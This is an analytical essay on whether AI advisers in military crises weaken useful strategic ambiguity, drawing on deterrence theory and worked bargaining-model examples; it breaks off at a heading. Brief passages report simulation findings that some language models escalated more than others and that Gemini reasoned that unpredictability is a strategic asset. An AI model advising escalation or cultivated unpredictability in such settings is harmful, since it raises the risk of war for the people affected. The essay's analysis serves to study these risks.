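# Does AI decision support in crises erode useful strategic ambiguity?

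## The question and the ideas behind it

Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving an adversary unsure what one will do. Governments have used it for decades in disputes where promising to fight seemed dangerous but refusing to fight seemed likely to invite aggression. AI that advises leaders in a crisis could weaken this ambiguity. If an adversary can predict the advice, leaders who follow it may become more predictable too, and may lose any advantage the adversary's uncertainty gave them.

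Doubt of this kind may have been useful in June 2025, when Israel was attacking Iran's nuclear programme and Tehran did not know whether the United States would join in. President Donald Trump told reporters, "I may do it, I may not do it," and added that "nobody knows what I'm going to do" (Associated Press, *Nobody knows*, 2025). He also said that it was not too late for Iran to give up the programme. Madhani (2025), in *'Nobody knows what I'm going to do,' Trump says on Iran*, reported that Trump did not want to order a strike but suggested that he would if ending the programme required it. This doubt left Iran's leaders something to bargain over, because they would have had no reason to concede anything if they had been certain either that he would stay out or that he would strike whatever they did.

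Suppose Trump had been using an AI system that sorted the intelligence, forecast Iran's responses and ranked his options. If Iranian analysts knew roughly how such systems rank options in cases like this one, they might have concluded that a strike was very likely, or very unlikely, and planned accordingly. This is the worry about AI advisers, and people raise it most often about systems that behave consistently, leave records or operate under fixed rules.

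AI is already close to such decisions. The United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform, helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through that platform. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that such systems mainly produce targets and do not address whether more and faster strikes bring success. The worry about ambiguity concerns higher-level decisions about whether to strike at all and what to let the adversary believe beforehand. Scholars have begun to study AI's role in these decisions too. *AI, Automated Systems and Resort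 to Force Decision Making* (2025), a policy report from the Australian National University, treats the displacement of human judgement as a possible problem for deterrence theory.

Some writers fear the reverse. In *Reassurance in the Age of AI*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Ngô Di Lân argued that opaque AI systems would make states harder to read, and that leaders would therefore have to reassure one another more often. Both fears could be right about different systems, but not about the same system at the same time.

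### Threats, promises and signals

Coercion is the use of threats to prevent an act (deterrence) or to force one (compellence). The political scientist Reid Pauly, in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), finds the same logic in a library that fines late borrowers and a parent who sends an insolent child to their room. The economist Thomas Schelling, who supplied much of the field's vocabulary, used cars to explain the difference between deterrence and compellence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A driver who parks across a road deters others from driving through, because any collision is now up to them. To make the parked driver move, another driver has to threaten a collision himself, by approaching so fast that only the parked driver can prevent it. Compellence also needs a deadline, because otherwise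 the target can keep putting off the demand. Trump's demand that Iran give up its programme was compellence.

Credibility is how likely the target thinks it is that the coercer will carry out a threat. Schelling took his example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies explosives to anarchists walks past the London police unharmed. He keeps nitroglycerin in his jacket and a hand on the detonator, and the police believe he would blow himself up along with them. He is safe as long as they believe this, whether or not he would do it.

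Assurance is the promise, spoken or implied, that the coercer will not attack a target that complies. Schelling wrote that "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only alongside an implied "And if you stop I won't." A target that expects punishment either way has no reason to give in. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that successful coercion requires a believable promise of restraint as much as a believable threat. Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps a coercer takes to make a threat more believable tend to make the promise less so. A leader who seems ready to strike on a whim may frighten a target but also convince it that complying will not help.

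A signal is a statement or act meant to tell an adversary what one intends or can bear. Schelling observed that sending a senior general to Berlin in a crisis hints that someone bolder than the civilians now holds authority. Some signals persuade because they can harm the sender. Pauly and Weiss, in *How Coercive Diplomacy Works*, include among these the "audience costs" of a threat, roughly the political damage a leader suffers at home for making one in public and then dropping it. But the sender does not control how a signal is interpreted. The announcement of an American Academy in Berlin (2026) talk on coercive diplomacy described credibility as arising from how decision-makers interpret signals in light of their existing beliefs. News that a leader consults an AI adviser would be a signal of this sort, and an adversary might read it as caution or as haste.

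The value of ambiguity also depends on what the adversary is unsure about. Schelling argued that deliberately keeping an enemy guessing about what the coercer will do leaves the enemy's defences less prepared and makes him more anxious. Doubt about what the coercer wants is different, because a target cannot meet terms it does not understand. Schelling's example was that "Go back" leads to "How far?" Trump's remarks in June 2025 were fairly clear about what he demanded and unclear about how he would respond, roughly as this reasoning recommends.

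### Three sources of doubt

Strategic ambiguity takes three forms, and the doubt in each comes from somewhere different.

A vague commitment is a policy that deliberately leaves unsaid whether or how a state would respond to a given act. American policy on Taiwan is the usual example. Joseph Nye, who served in the Clinton administration, recalled in Diplomatic Courier's *How to Prevent a War Over Taiwan* that people in Beijing asked him in 1995 whether the United States would risk war for the island. He replied that it was possible, though no one could be sure, and reminded them that Washington had placed Korea outside its defence perimeter in 1950 and was fighting Chinese troops there within the year. The vagueness also restrained Taiwan, since a firm guarantee might have tempted it to declare independence.

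Britain does something similar with nuclear weapons. *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a UK government booklet from August 2026, commits the country to "deliberate ambiguity" about when, how and at what scale it would contemplate using them. It also states that Britain would consider using them only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies. An earlier government booklet explained that the ambiguity is meant to complicate a potential aggressor's calculations. This policy doesn't depend on a prime minister's temperament, and an AI adviser wouldn't change it. The adviser would matter only when the policy doesn't settle what to do and somebody has to choose. If Beijing could forecast what Washington would choose over Taiwan, Washington's silence would no longer hide much.

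An unpredictable leader is one who others believe might act against an ordinary calculation of costs and benefits. Schelling thought that a government could sometimes get "a little credit" for being impulsive or unreliable. In a madman strategy, a name that goes back to Richard Nixon, a leader cultivates a reputation for irrationality or volatility so that others will believe extreme threats. AI advice bears more directly on this form of ambiguity, which depends on how others see the leader, than on a vague commitment. An adversary who learns that a volatile leader now receives AI advice may stop expecting wild acts, provided the adversary also thinks the leader listens to it.

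Risk beyond control is a danger of war that one side deliberately raises to frighten the other, though neither side fully controls it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) called this the threat that leaves something to chance. He distinguished it from a threat of the form "I may or may not, according as I choose", which is very nearly what Trump said about Iran. In Schelling's version, the threatener adds that "even I can't be altogether sure." He gives the example of a man in a rowing boat who wants his companion to row. Nobody believes the man if he says he will drown them both unless the companion rows, but if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the companion has a reason to pick up the oars.

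The uncertainty in such a threat comes from things the leader doesn't control, such as a false alarm, a mechanical failure, a panicking officer or an ally nobody can restrain. So even a leader whose every decision could be foreseen could create this kind of fear by moving forces into a place where accidents happen. AI advice might reduce the danger if it helped catch false alarms, but it might also increase the danger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that AI systems always carry some chance of unexpected behaviour or failure.

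Real crises mix these forms. In the same week, a president can decline to commit himself, rely on a reputation for unpredictability, and send ships into a crowded strait. An AI adviser could weaken one of these sources of doubt without affecting the others.

### What kind of machine

AI decision support is software that sorts information, forecasts reactions or recommends options while a person decides. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists three possible uses of language models for strategic decision-makers: summarising documents, predicting an adversary's moves and recommending actions. The type of use matters for ambiguity because a summary leaves a leader's choice about as open as it was, while a ranked list of options could narrow it. Analysts at RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that AI can flag an anomaly and generate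 responses in seconds, but leaders must still judge what a rival intends and how their own moves will look.

Discussions of AI and nuclear weapons often conflate decision support with automated launch systems, which would fire weapons when set conditions were met, without a further human decision. The nearest real example is Perimetr, the Soviet-era retaliatory system that Western analysts call the Dead Hand. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, argued that on a purely rational view such a system reduces strategic ambiguity and therefore deters better, because the adversary knows in advance what will trigger it. He added that automating the decision also creates new uncertainty, since spoofing or corrupted data could trigger a launch.

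Schelling also imagined a "little black box" with a roulette wheel inside that might start a total war on any given day until the other side complied. Its rules are public and nobody can stop it, but no one knows on which day it might start the war. A machine can therefore follow fixed rules and still leave the outcome to chance. When a machine only advises, predicting its output is not enough to predict the decision, because the leader may ignore the advice. This distinction weakens when a leader approves whatever the machine recommends, and how often people do that is an empirical question.

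People also confuse three properties of the advisers. An adviser is predictable if an outsider who knows the situation can say in advance what it will recommend. It is auditable if it leaves records that let others check what it advised and why. It is constrained if its makers or users have built or instructed it never to recommend or take certain actions.

A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. A program that picked among five options at random and logged every pick would be fully auditable, but nobody could predict it. A model that always urged a blockade and kept no records would be predictable but impossible to audit. A system that may never recommend a nuclear first strike might still waver between sanctions, a blockade and doing nothing, so an adversary who knew the rule could exclude a first strike but would learn little about the other options. In a dispute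 where the weaker side relies on nuclear weapons, though, a first strike could be the whole threat. Records help an adversary directly only if he can get them during the crisis. An inquiry that opens the files five years later would be too late to help him, although a leader who expects such an inquiry might behave differently now.

### Five conditions

For AI advice to deprive a leader of a useful kind of ambiguity, five conditions must all hold. Conditions 1 and 5 concern whether ambiguity is worth having, and conditions 2 to 4 concern whether AI advice takes it away. Even if each condition is likely, all five together may be unlikely. For example, if each had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 17% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones surely differ between the three forms of ambiguity.

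1. Being hard to predict helps the leader. The adversary's doubt has to make him more careful or more willing to concede. It could instead make him dig in, or strike early because he fears an attack is coming regardless.

2. AI advice makes the leader's choices more regular. For this the advice has to be fairly stable from one occasion to the next, and the leader has to follow it often enough for the stability to carry over. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that decision-makers in a crisis would probably be reluctant to delegate the final decision to an AI system. It also thought that such systems could challenge leaders' assumptions, which might pull a leader away from habits that an adversary already knew.

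3. The adversary can see or infer this regularity. Commercial models may make the inference easier, because a rival can put its own version of the crisis to the same product, though without the secret intelligence and instructions that shape the real answers. A mistaken belief would do as well as a correct one: an adversary who wrongly thinks that a cautious machine steers the leader will discount the leader's threats all the same. The Washington think tank CSIS treated such knowledge as important enough to design a game around. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, two groups of experienced players faced the same crisis with different intelligence about the rival's AI.

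4. The leader cannot restore the doubt. He might keep the adviser secret, or make a show of overruling it. He might also turn to risk beyond control and take steps whose consequences no adviser could forecast. If any of these is cheap and works, the adversary is soon guessing again.

5. The loss outweighs what clearer signals gain. A leader who is easier to read finds it harder to bluff and easier to reassure. CSIS argued that algorithms which reduce uncertainty are likely to support deterrence, and on that view predictability could be an advantage in itself. In the Iranian case, Tehran might have feared a more predictable president less and also believed him more readily when he implied that giving up the programme would spare it a strike. Whether that would have left Iran more or less willing to concede depends on which it doubted more, the threat or the promise.

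## What bargaining models say about being hard to predict

Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have studied threats by treating a crisis as a game in which each side chooses while guessing the other's choice. Their models bear on whether ambiguity is worth having (conditions 1 and 5). None of them includes an AI adviser, so they can't show whether AI advice reduces ambiguity.

The simplest argument for unpredictability comes from games like poker, where whatever one player wins the others lose. A player who bets only on strong hands wins little, because the others learn to fold when he bets, so he does better to bluff occasionally and at random. Schelling (1959) wrote in *Randomization of threats and promises* that the essence of randomising in such games is to stop an adversary from deducing how one will play. A general choosing between two beaches for a landing has a similar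 reason to be unpredictable.

A crisis differs from poker because both sides usually lose by fighting. Schelling argued that when a game mixes conflict with common interest, a player who makes a threat wants the other side to foresee his response correctly. In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017), the game theorist Sandeep Baliga uses the example of an employer who pays people at random, which gives them no reason to work. The poker argument therefore doesn't apply to coercion, and ambiguity in a crisis needs a different justification.

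### Why it can pay to seem dangerous

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it, so the victim has reason to doubt it. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, first given as a lecture in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) named four ways around this problem. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, which some people might now use a machine to do. He can put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs out. He can make the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do. Or he can appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was.

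Of the four methods, binding oneself and putting up a forfeit make a threatener easier to predict, and only the other two rely on uncertainty about what the threatener will do. Ellsberg called the highest chance of punishment at which a victim would still refuse the "critical risk". Any of the four methods succeeds if it raises the victim's estimate of the chance of punishment above that level.

Another lecture in the series, "The Political Uses of Madness", distinguished two things that people tend to call madness. A leader may have abnormal payoffs, meaning that he wants things other leaders don't want or minds losses less than they do. He might, for example, prefer war to humiliation. Once an adversary knows this, the leader's behaviour is easy to forecast, and his threats are credible because he would choose to carry them out. A leader may instead be unpredictable, so that even people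 who know what he wants can't say what he will do next. The political scientist Roseanne McManus later tested a similar distinction against the historical record.

Schelling described the same advantage in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He imagined a man who comes to the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets ten dollars. The man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because people would doubt that a sane-looking man would go through with it.

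Schelling also wrote about the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Invented numbers show how little doubt it takes to make a driver swerve. Suppose a driver scores 1 for winning, -1 for swerving while the other drives on, -10 for a crash, and 0 if both swerve. He should then keep going only if he thinks the chance that the other will keep going is below 10%. An opponent who looks drunk enough to raise that estimate from 5% to 15% gives him reason to swerve, even though the opponent will probably swerve too. The strategist Herman Kahn imagined a driver who arrives drunk and then throws his steering wheel out of the window. Throwing away the wheel makes him perfectly predictable, which is a stronger threat than the unpredictability of being drunk, unless the other driver has just thrown his away too.

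The same arithmetic applies to risks that a government does not fully control. Few people would believe a government that promised certain nuclear war over a small island, but many might well believe that it would send ships there and accept a 15% chance of the crisis getting out of hand. Schelling complained that people spoke of a trip wire, a small force whose destruction would draw in a larger one, as if it either worked or did not, when he thought an adversary could expect it to work with any probability in between. The danger also has to stop when the target gives in, as it does in the rowing boat once the companion picks up the oars.

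Neither Ellsberg nor Schelling thought the madman strategy wise in practice. Ellsberg's example of a leader who succeeded through irrationality was Hitler, whom he did not recommend as a model. Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, list Schelling among the scholars who doubted the strategy would work in the nuclear age, and name Henry Kissinger as its chief defender.

### How doubt leads to war

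The main argument against ambiguity starts by asking why wars happen at all, since war is costly and there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) gives two main answers that don't assume anyone is irrational. States have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, and they sometimes can't trust each other to keep a bargain.

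An invented example shows how private information can do harm. Two states dispute a province worth 100 to each. The northern state would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is therefore worth 50 on average to the north and 30 to the south, and both sides prefer any division that gives the north between 50 and 70 to war. If the south makes the only offer and knows these values, it offers 50 and the north accepts.

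Now suppose the south thinks there is a 20% chance that the north is more determined than it looks and would lose only 2 by fighting. A north that determined would fight rather than take less than 58. If the south offers 58, it avoids war and keeps 42. If it offers 50, it has an 80% chance of keeping 50 and a 20% chance of a war worth 30 to it, which averages 46. So the south makes the lower offer and accepts a 20% chance of war, even though a peaceful division was available. The north can't convince the south by announcing that it is determined, because a less determined north would announce the same thing in the hope of getting 58.

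Greater uncertainty doesn't always make war more likely. If the south thought there was a 50% chance that the north was determined, the low offer would give it only 40 on average, so it would make the safer offer of 58. This fits Gartzke's (1999) qualification in *War Is in the Error Term* that, on Fearon's account, uncertainty is necessary for war but not sufficient. Gartzke adds that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is almost like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

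The example also shows why a state might be tempted to make itself hard to read. The south's doubt doesn't hurt the north. A determined north gets 58 whether it settles or fights, and a less determined one gets at least 50 and sometimes 58. The south bears the whole loss. This result depends on the south making the only offer, and when both sides make themselves hard to read, both will end up worse off.

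Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, found that states will create uncertainty about their own strength even when there was none to begin with. In their models, two states choose how much to arm and then bargain. If each knew exactly what the other had built, they would settle without fighting. But then either could save money by secretly building less and still get the same settlement. So each keeps the other guessing about its exact strength, which creates a risk of war that neither intended. A government may have good reason to be ambiguous even when the two sides together would be better off without ambiguity.

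Some evidence from models suggests that plain speaking helps prevent war. In Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), threatened states can do more than back down or stand firm. The model shows that wars can happen because determined states choose, for their own reasons, to stay ambiguous about their intentions, even though stating them would have avoided the war. In his simulations, ordinary diplomatic statements, which carry no direct penalty, reduced the likelihood of conflict.

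### Pretending to be mad

Acharya and Grillo tested the madman strategy more directly. In their bargaining game, a leader may be a "crazy type" who always takes the more aggressive option. In the simplest version, a potential attacker first chooses whether to attack a defender. If attacked, the defender surrenders or retaliates. If the defender retaliates, the attacker chooses an armistice or total war.

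In the worked example, peace is worth 2 to the attacker and 3 to the defender. The defender's surrender is worth 3 to the attacker and 1 to the defender, an armistice is worth 1.9 and 1.1, and total war is worth 0 to both. If both leaders are rational and each knows the other is, the attacker keeps the peace. He expects the defender to fight back, because the defender knows a rational attacker would then accept an armistice, which would leave the attacker with 1.9 instead of 2.

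Now suppose the defender thinks there is a 1% chance that the attacker is crazy. A rational attacker can't always stay peaceful. If only crazy attackers attacked, the defender would take any attack as proof of madness and surrender, so a rational attacker would be tempted to attack. He can't always attack either, because the defender would then learn nothing from an attack and, still 99% sure that he was rational, would fight back. In the only stable outcome, the rational attacker attacks about 10% of the time and the defender fights back about 91% of the time.

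So a 1% doubt about one leader's sanity leads to war about 10% of the time, and in roughly nine out of ten of those wars both leaders are rational. On average, the pretender gains nothing and the defender is worse off. The pretender's successful and failed bluffs cancel out, leaving him with the payoff of 2 he would have had from peace.

The strategy does work if the doubt is larger to begin with. If the chance of madness in the same game rises from 1% to 10%, the defender does slightly better by surrendering (worth 1) than by retaliating (worth 0.99 on average), so the attacker can attack every time and get 3. The defender's better choice changes from retaliating to surrendering when the doubt reaches about 9%. Acting wild once or twice can raise the doubt that far for a leader whom people already half suspect of madness, but not for one known to be steady.

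In the fuller model, either leader might be mad, and the defender can make offers. In Acharya and Grillo's account, a leader has a motive to build a reputation for madness to get better terms, and his opponent has a motive to act tough to stop him from trying it too often. Pretending gains nothing on average when both leaders are very likely sane, can help when people think the pretender is fairly likely to be mad, and isn't worth trying when the opponent is probably mad himself. In one numerical example, where each leader is thought to have a 1% chance of being mad, about three quarters of the wars are between two rational leaders.

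The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that the crazy attacker, though greedy, stops once he has received a large enough offer. Acharya and Grillo acknowledge that this rules out leaders who come back for more each time someone appeases them, and suggest that case for future work. Defenders may not expect real leaders with a reputation for wildness to stop. A defender who expected a new demand next month would have much less reason to give in to this one.

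### Hiding weapons and hiding commitments

Leaders can also be ambiguous about what weapons they have. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small state that may have acquired advanced weapons and a big power deciding whether to attack it. The small state can refuse inspections, which leaves the big power uncertain whether it has the weapons.

The big power may be a dove that will never attack, a hawk that will attack regardless, or an opportunist that will attack only if the small state seems unarmed. Doubt about whether the state is armed can deter the opportunist. Suppose it would gain 10 by attacking an unarmed state, and that the state's being armed would reduce this payoff by 60. If we ignore the harm from leaving the weapons in place, the opportunist will hold back whenever it puts the chance of weapons above one in six. Baliga and Sjöström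 call this "deterrence by doubt", a phrase they take from writing on Iraq.

Surprisingly, they find that the big power may be better off too. If inspectors could always reveal the truth, an unarmed state would invite attack, so it would try hard to arm. If doubt remains, the state has less need of real weapons and may not build them. When weapons are moderately expensive, every kind of big power prefers the doubt. If weapons are so expensive that the small state wouldn't build them even if inspectors could reveal the truth, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are cheap, the state will probably build them anyway, and an opportunistic big power would prefer to know.

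The small state's ambiguity can hurt it. If it has weapons, some opportunists who would have stayed away from a proven arsenal will attack by mistake. But in this model, if it showed the weapons, the big power would take that as a sign that the small state's leader is crazy and might pass them to terrorists.

Baliga and Sjöström cite Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to dispel the doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003. In their model, doubt deters opportunists but not hawks.

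Deterrence by doubt also works only if the threat is sometimes real. In models where nobody is fooled on average, if the small state never armed, the big power would work this out and the doubt would vanish. The same holds for the madman strategy, since a leader whom everybody knows to be bluffing frightens no one.

Vagueness can also be useful in models with more than one audience. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel 2015) models a state with one adversary that would attack if the state looked weak and another that would strike first if it looked strong. The state's best policy can be to hide its strength, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

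*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* applies similar reasoning to Taiwan and gives the strongest formal argument for a vague commitment. An American refusal to help would invite a Chinese attack, while a firm guarantee would tempt Taiwan to spend less on its own defence. In this model, the policy that deters best leaves both sides unable to assign a probability to American intervention. China then behaves as if the United States would fight, and Taiwan behaves as if it would not.

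Strategic ambiguity works if each side plans for the possibility it likes least. Ellsberg's work on choice found that many people dislike this kind of doubt, in which they don't know the odds, more than a known risk. But a confident government in Beijing might take Washington's silence as a sign that the United States would stay out.

### Doubt about defiance and doubt about compliance

In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus (2017) found that threats are useful in more situations than assurances. There is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat helps a state get a better one within that range. Assurances are necessary only when there would be a war without them, either because the sides put too little value on a compromise or because power is shifting between them.

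Shifting power matters for coercion because meeting a demand may itself cause the shift. A state that surrenders its weapons or border defences will be easier to attack afterwards. Kydd and McManus also consider false assurances, including Hitler's claim during the Sudetenland crisis of 1938 that he had no further territorial demands in Europe. He occupied Prague less than six months later. Baliga made a similar point about North Korea, whose leaders know that Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme and later lost his life. Cebul and colleagues trace the assurance dilemma to the coercer's power, which strengthens its threats but weakens its assurances, and they see a reputation for restraint as the main remedy.

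A simple calculation brings the arguments for and against ambiguity together. It is an illustration, and it leaves out a great deal. A target values the thing in dispute at v, and an attack would cost it c. It expects an attack with probability p if it defies the coercer and with probability q if it complies. Defying is worth v − pc to the target, since it keeps the stake but runs the higher risk. Complying is worth −qc, since it gives up the stake and still runs some risk. The target therefore yields when −qc is greater than v − pc, which rearranges to

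(p − q)c > v.

Whether the target yields depends on the gap between p, the chance of attack if it resists, and q, the chance of attack if it complies. If it would lose v = 10 by complying and c = 100 by being attacked, it yields only if complying cuts the chance of attack by more than ten percentage points. This threshold is Ellsberg's critical risk, adjusted for the possibility that the target is attacked even after giving in.

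| Leader | p (if defied) | q (if obeyed) | (p − q)c | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4 | Defies |
| Slightly volatile | 0.20 | 0.04 | 16 | Yields |
| Very volatile | 0.50 | 0.45 | 5 | Defies |

The ordinary leader fails to win a concession because hardly anyone expects him to attack, and the chance of war is 5%. The slightly volatile leader wins the concession, with a 4% chance of war. The very volatile leader is far more frightening than either, but the target defies him because he is nearly as likely to attack if it gives in. He gets no concession and a 50% chance of war. Baliga described the same problem when he said that a successful madman has to do something crazy when refused and be accommodating when obeyed, and that a leader who can do this is no longer mad.

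The same calculation applies to Ellsberg's distinction between abnormal payoffs and erratic behaviour. A leader with abnormal payoffs, who cares fanatically about one issue and nothing else, might have p = 0.50 and q = 0.01, a gap of 49 percentage points, and the target yields at once. Erratic behaviour tends to raise both p and q.

Small changes to the assumptions can undo the slightly volatile leader's success. If the target secretly values the stake at 20 instead of 10, it defies him, and the chance of war is 20%, compared with 5% under the ordinary leader. The slightly volatile leader is therefore betting on how much the target values the stake, which the target often has reason to hide. He can also fail if complying leaves the target so exposed that it would lose 300 in a later attack. The target's expected loss from war is still 20 if it defies him, but is now 12 if it complies. Complying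 therefore reduces that expected loss by only 8, less than the 10 at stake, so the target defies him.

A target could also strike first instead of complying or defying. Suppose its expected loss from doing so is 35. Complying is better against the slightly volatile leader, because the target then loses only 4. But against the very volatile leader, the target loses 45 by complying and a net 40 by defying, so striking first is its best option. Schelling devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to this danger, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

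The calculation also shows that doubt alone doesn't help a leader. A target that weighs the odds will treat "somewhere between 10% and 30%" the same as a known 20%. Ambiguity about how a leader would respond to defiance helps him only if it raises the target's estimate of p, so it suits a leader whom the target would otherwise expect to back down. If the target already expects him to strike, being vague can only weaken his threat. The exception is a target that plans for the worst, as both sides do in the Taiwan model, and would treat the same range as 30%.

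Doubt about what follows compliance does not help a coercer in this way. Whatever raises q makes giving in less attractive, and a pessimistic target will assume the highest q it thinks possible. So ambiguity is useful when it concerns what a leader will do if the other side refuses, but he needs to be as predictable as he can about what he will do if it agrees. The very volatile leader in the table could get his concession by persuading the target that giving in would cut the chance of attack to below 40%, without reducing the threat to those who refuse.

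## How AI advice could make a leader easier or harder to read

Whether an AI adviser would remove an adversary's doubt (conditions 2 to 4) depends on what the adversary can find out. To predict a leader's choice from his software, an adversary has to work out what the software will recommend and how much the leader lets it decide. There is no well-documented case of an adversary doing this in a real crisis. The mechanisms discussed here are therefore only possibilities, and there is little evidence yet of how strong they are.

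An invented example shows how much depends on both steps. Suppose a leader will either strike or hold back, and an adversary guesses correctly half the time. The adversary then gets a copy of the leader's AI adviser that gives the same recommendation as the real one 80% of the time. If the leader lets the recommendation decide 70% of the time and otherwise chooses as he would have without it, an adversary who bets on the copy's answer will be right 71% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5). If the copy matches only 60% of the time and the leader lets the recommendation decide half the time, the figure drops to 55%, only slightly above the original 50%.

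### Ways to become easier to read

If a leader's staff use a commercial AI model, the cheapest way for a rival to predict its advice is to buy access to the same one. The rival would need to know which product and version the staff use, and what instructions and secret intelligence they give it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a rival who tested the wrong model could badly misjudge the advice. A model may also answer the same question differently on different days, but the rival could still estimate the odds of each answer by asking a few hundred times.

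Published rules and limits on AI let an adversary rule out some of a leader's options. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, reports that Paul Dean, an American arms control official, pledged in May 2024 that Washington would never let AI decide on nuclear use, and called on Moscow and Beijing to give the same pledge. Dean's pledge left open what the humans in charge would decide. A rule that forbade a system to recommend a blockade would reveal more. To rely on it, the adversary would have to know that the system in use contains the rule, that nobody will lift it in an emergency, and that the leader won't get the same idea from a general. CSET describes public AI policies as a way of "tying hands", because a government that breaks one suffers politically. That gives the adversary some reason to believe the rule, though a government fighting for its survival might break it anyway.

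A vague commitment is also hard to build into decision software. Software that ranks options over Taiwan has to give some weight to defending the island and some to avoiding war with China. American policy doesn't state those weights, so the staff who set up the system must choose them or accept whatever the model absorbed from its training data. Often the government has no settled answer. Schelling argued that no government has a firm plan for every contingency, because even its own members can't determine in advance how the considerations will add up in a future crisis. Setting up the software pushes officials to settle part of the question early and keep the answer in a file. Beijing would gain from this only if it stole or inferred the contents and knew that the president hadn't changed his mind since. A leak could also do damage in Taipei, where a high weight on defending the island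 would look like the guarantee that Washington has avoided giving. Staff could reduce the danger by running the system with several sets of weights and showing the president how the ranking changes, which leaves the choice with him.

Records of AI advice can make a leader easier to read if he fears their exposure. If a system advises against a strike, the president strikes anyway, and the log leaks to the newspapers, his opponents can use it against him. A president who expects this has a reason to stay close to the advice, which makes him easier to predict for anyone who can predict the advice. The adversary doesn't need to see the log, only to know that it exists, that the president worries about leaks, and roughly which way the advice leans. If it leans towards striking, the same fear makes the threat more believable, because the president would have to explain why he held back.

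Finally, one adviser may replace many. Schelling considered the number of people involved a source of unpredictability, because they differ in their values and their estimates of the enemy, and a hurried decision may depend on who is in the room and which studies the staff have finished. If every ministry consults the same model, the leader may get more similar advice, and an adversary would have one source to forecast instead of a dozen. To benefit, he would have to know that the offices share a system and that dissenters have no other way to reach the leader. The Carnegie Endowment thought that AI might either combat groupthink or make it worse. Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, expects many specialised models, with separate ones for mapping escalation, estimating military effects and modelling the adversary's perceptions. That would resemble a present-day national security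 staff, although the specialised models might give similar advice if they all ran on the same underlying one.

### Ways to become harder to read

A government can keep its AI adviser secret, or reveal that it exists but not how it works. Officials who spoke to Lawfare about using AI for deterrence preferred the second option. Anthony Finkelstein, then Britain's chief scientific adviser for national security, wanted rivals to know that the systems existed but not their technical details. An adversary who knows only that much can't tell whether the system's advice tends to be cautious or bold.

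The leader can also ignore the advice, and an adversary will find it hard to learn how often he does. The adversary can see what the leader did in past crises but would also need the AI's recommendations, which stay confidential. A leader might also follow the AI's advice on fuel and shipping but never on whether to strike, in which case an overall average would mislead. Publicly overruling the AI proves little, because he can stage it.

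Many writers cite the opacity of AI models as a further source of doubt. Zatsepina notes that a system's internal reasoning is often obscure even to its operators. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War (2025)* describes a "predictability problem", the difficulty of anticipating what such systems will do even when they work as designed. But a rival doesn't need to understand a model's reasoning to predict its answers. A rival with the same model can run it to learn how it tends to respond, so opacity protects a leader best when the rival has no copy.

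AI advice could also encourage unpredictability. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which set language models against one another in simulated nuclear crises, Google's Gemini produced reasoning that treated a reputation for unpredictability as a strategic asset. A leader who followed advice from such a model might become more erratic.

This leaves an adversary unsure how far the leader trusts the AI, but that doubt won't necessarily make the adversary more careful. The CSIS game gives some evidence about how people respond to a similar doubt. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security, defended an ally against a nuclear-armed rival whose moves were scripted. One group knew the extent of the rival's AI and the other did not. In the opening round, the two groups applied about the same pressure overall. But the uninformed group chose mid-level moves meant to test the rival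 60% of the time, against 36% for the informed group, which used more of the mildest signals. After the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, the uninformed group retaliated more forcefully, a statistically significant difference.

In the game, players facing a rival's unknown AI probed it and later escalated more, although they stayed below the nuclear threshold. They also tried harder to resolve the uncertainty through diplomacy. The game was small, its countries were fictional, and it tested uncertainty about AI throughout a rival's military, which is broader than uncertainty about one leader's trust in one adviser. Still, the results suggest that a mysterious AI adviser may not frighten rivals into backing off.

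### Restraint towards whom?

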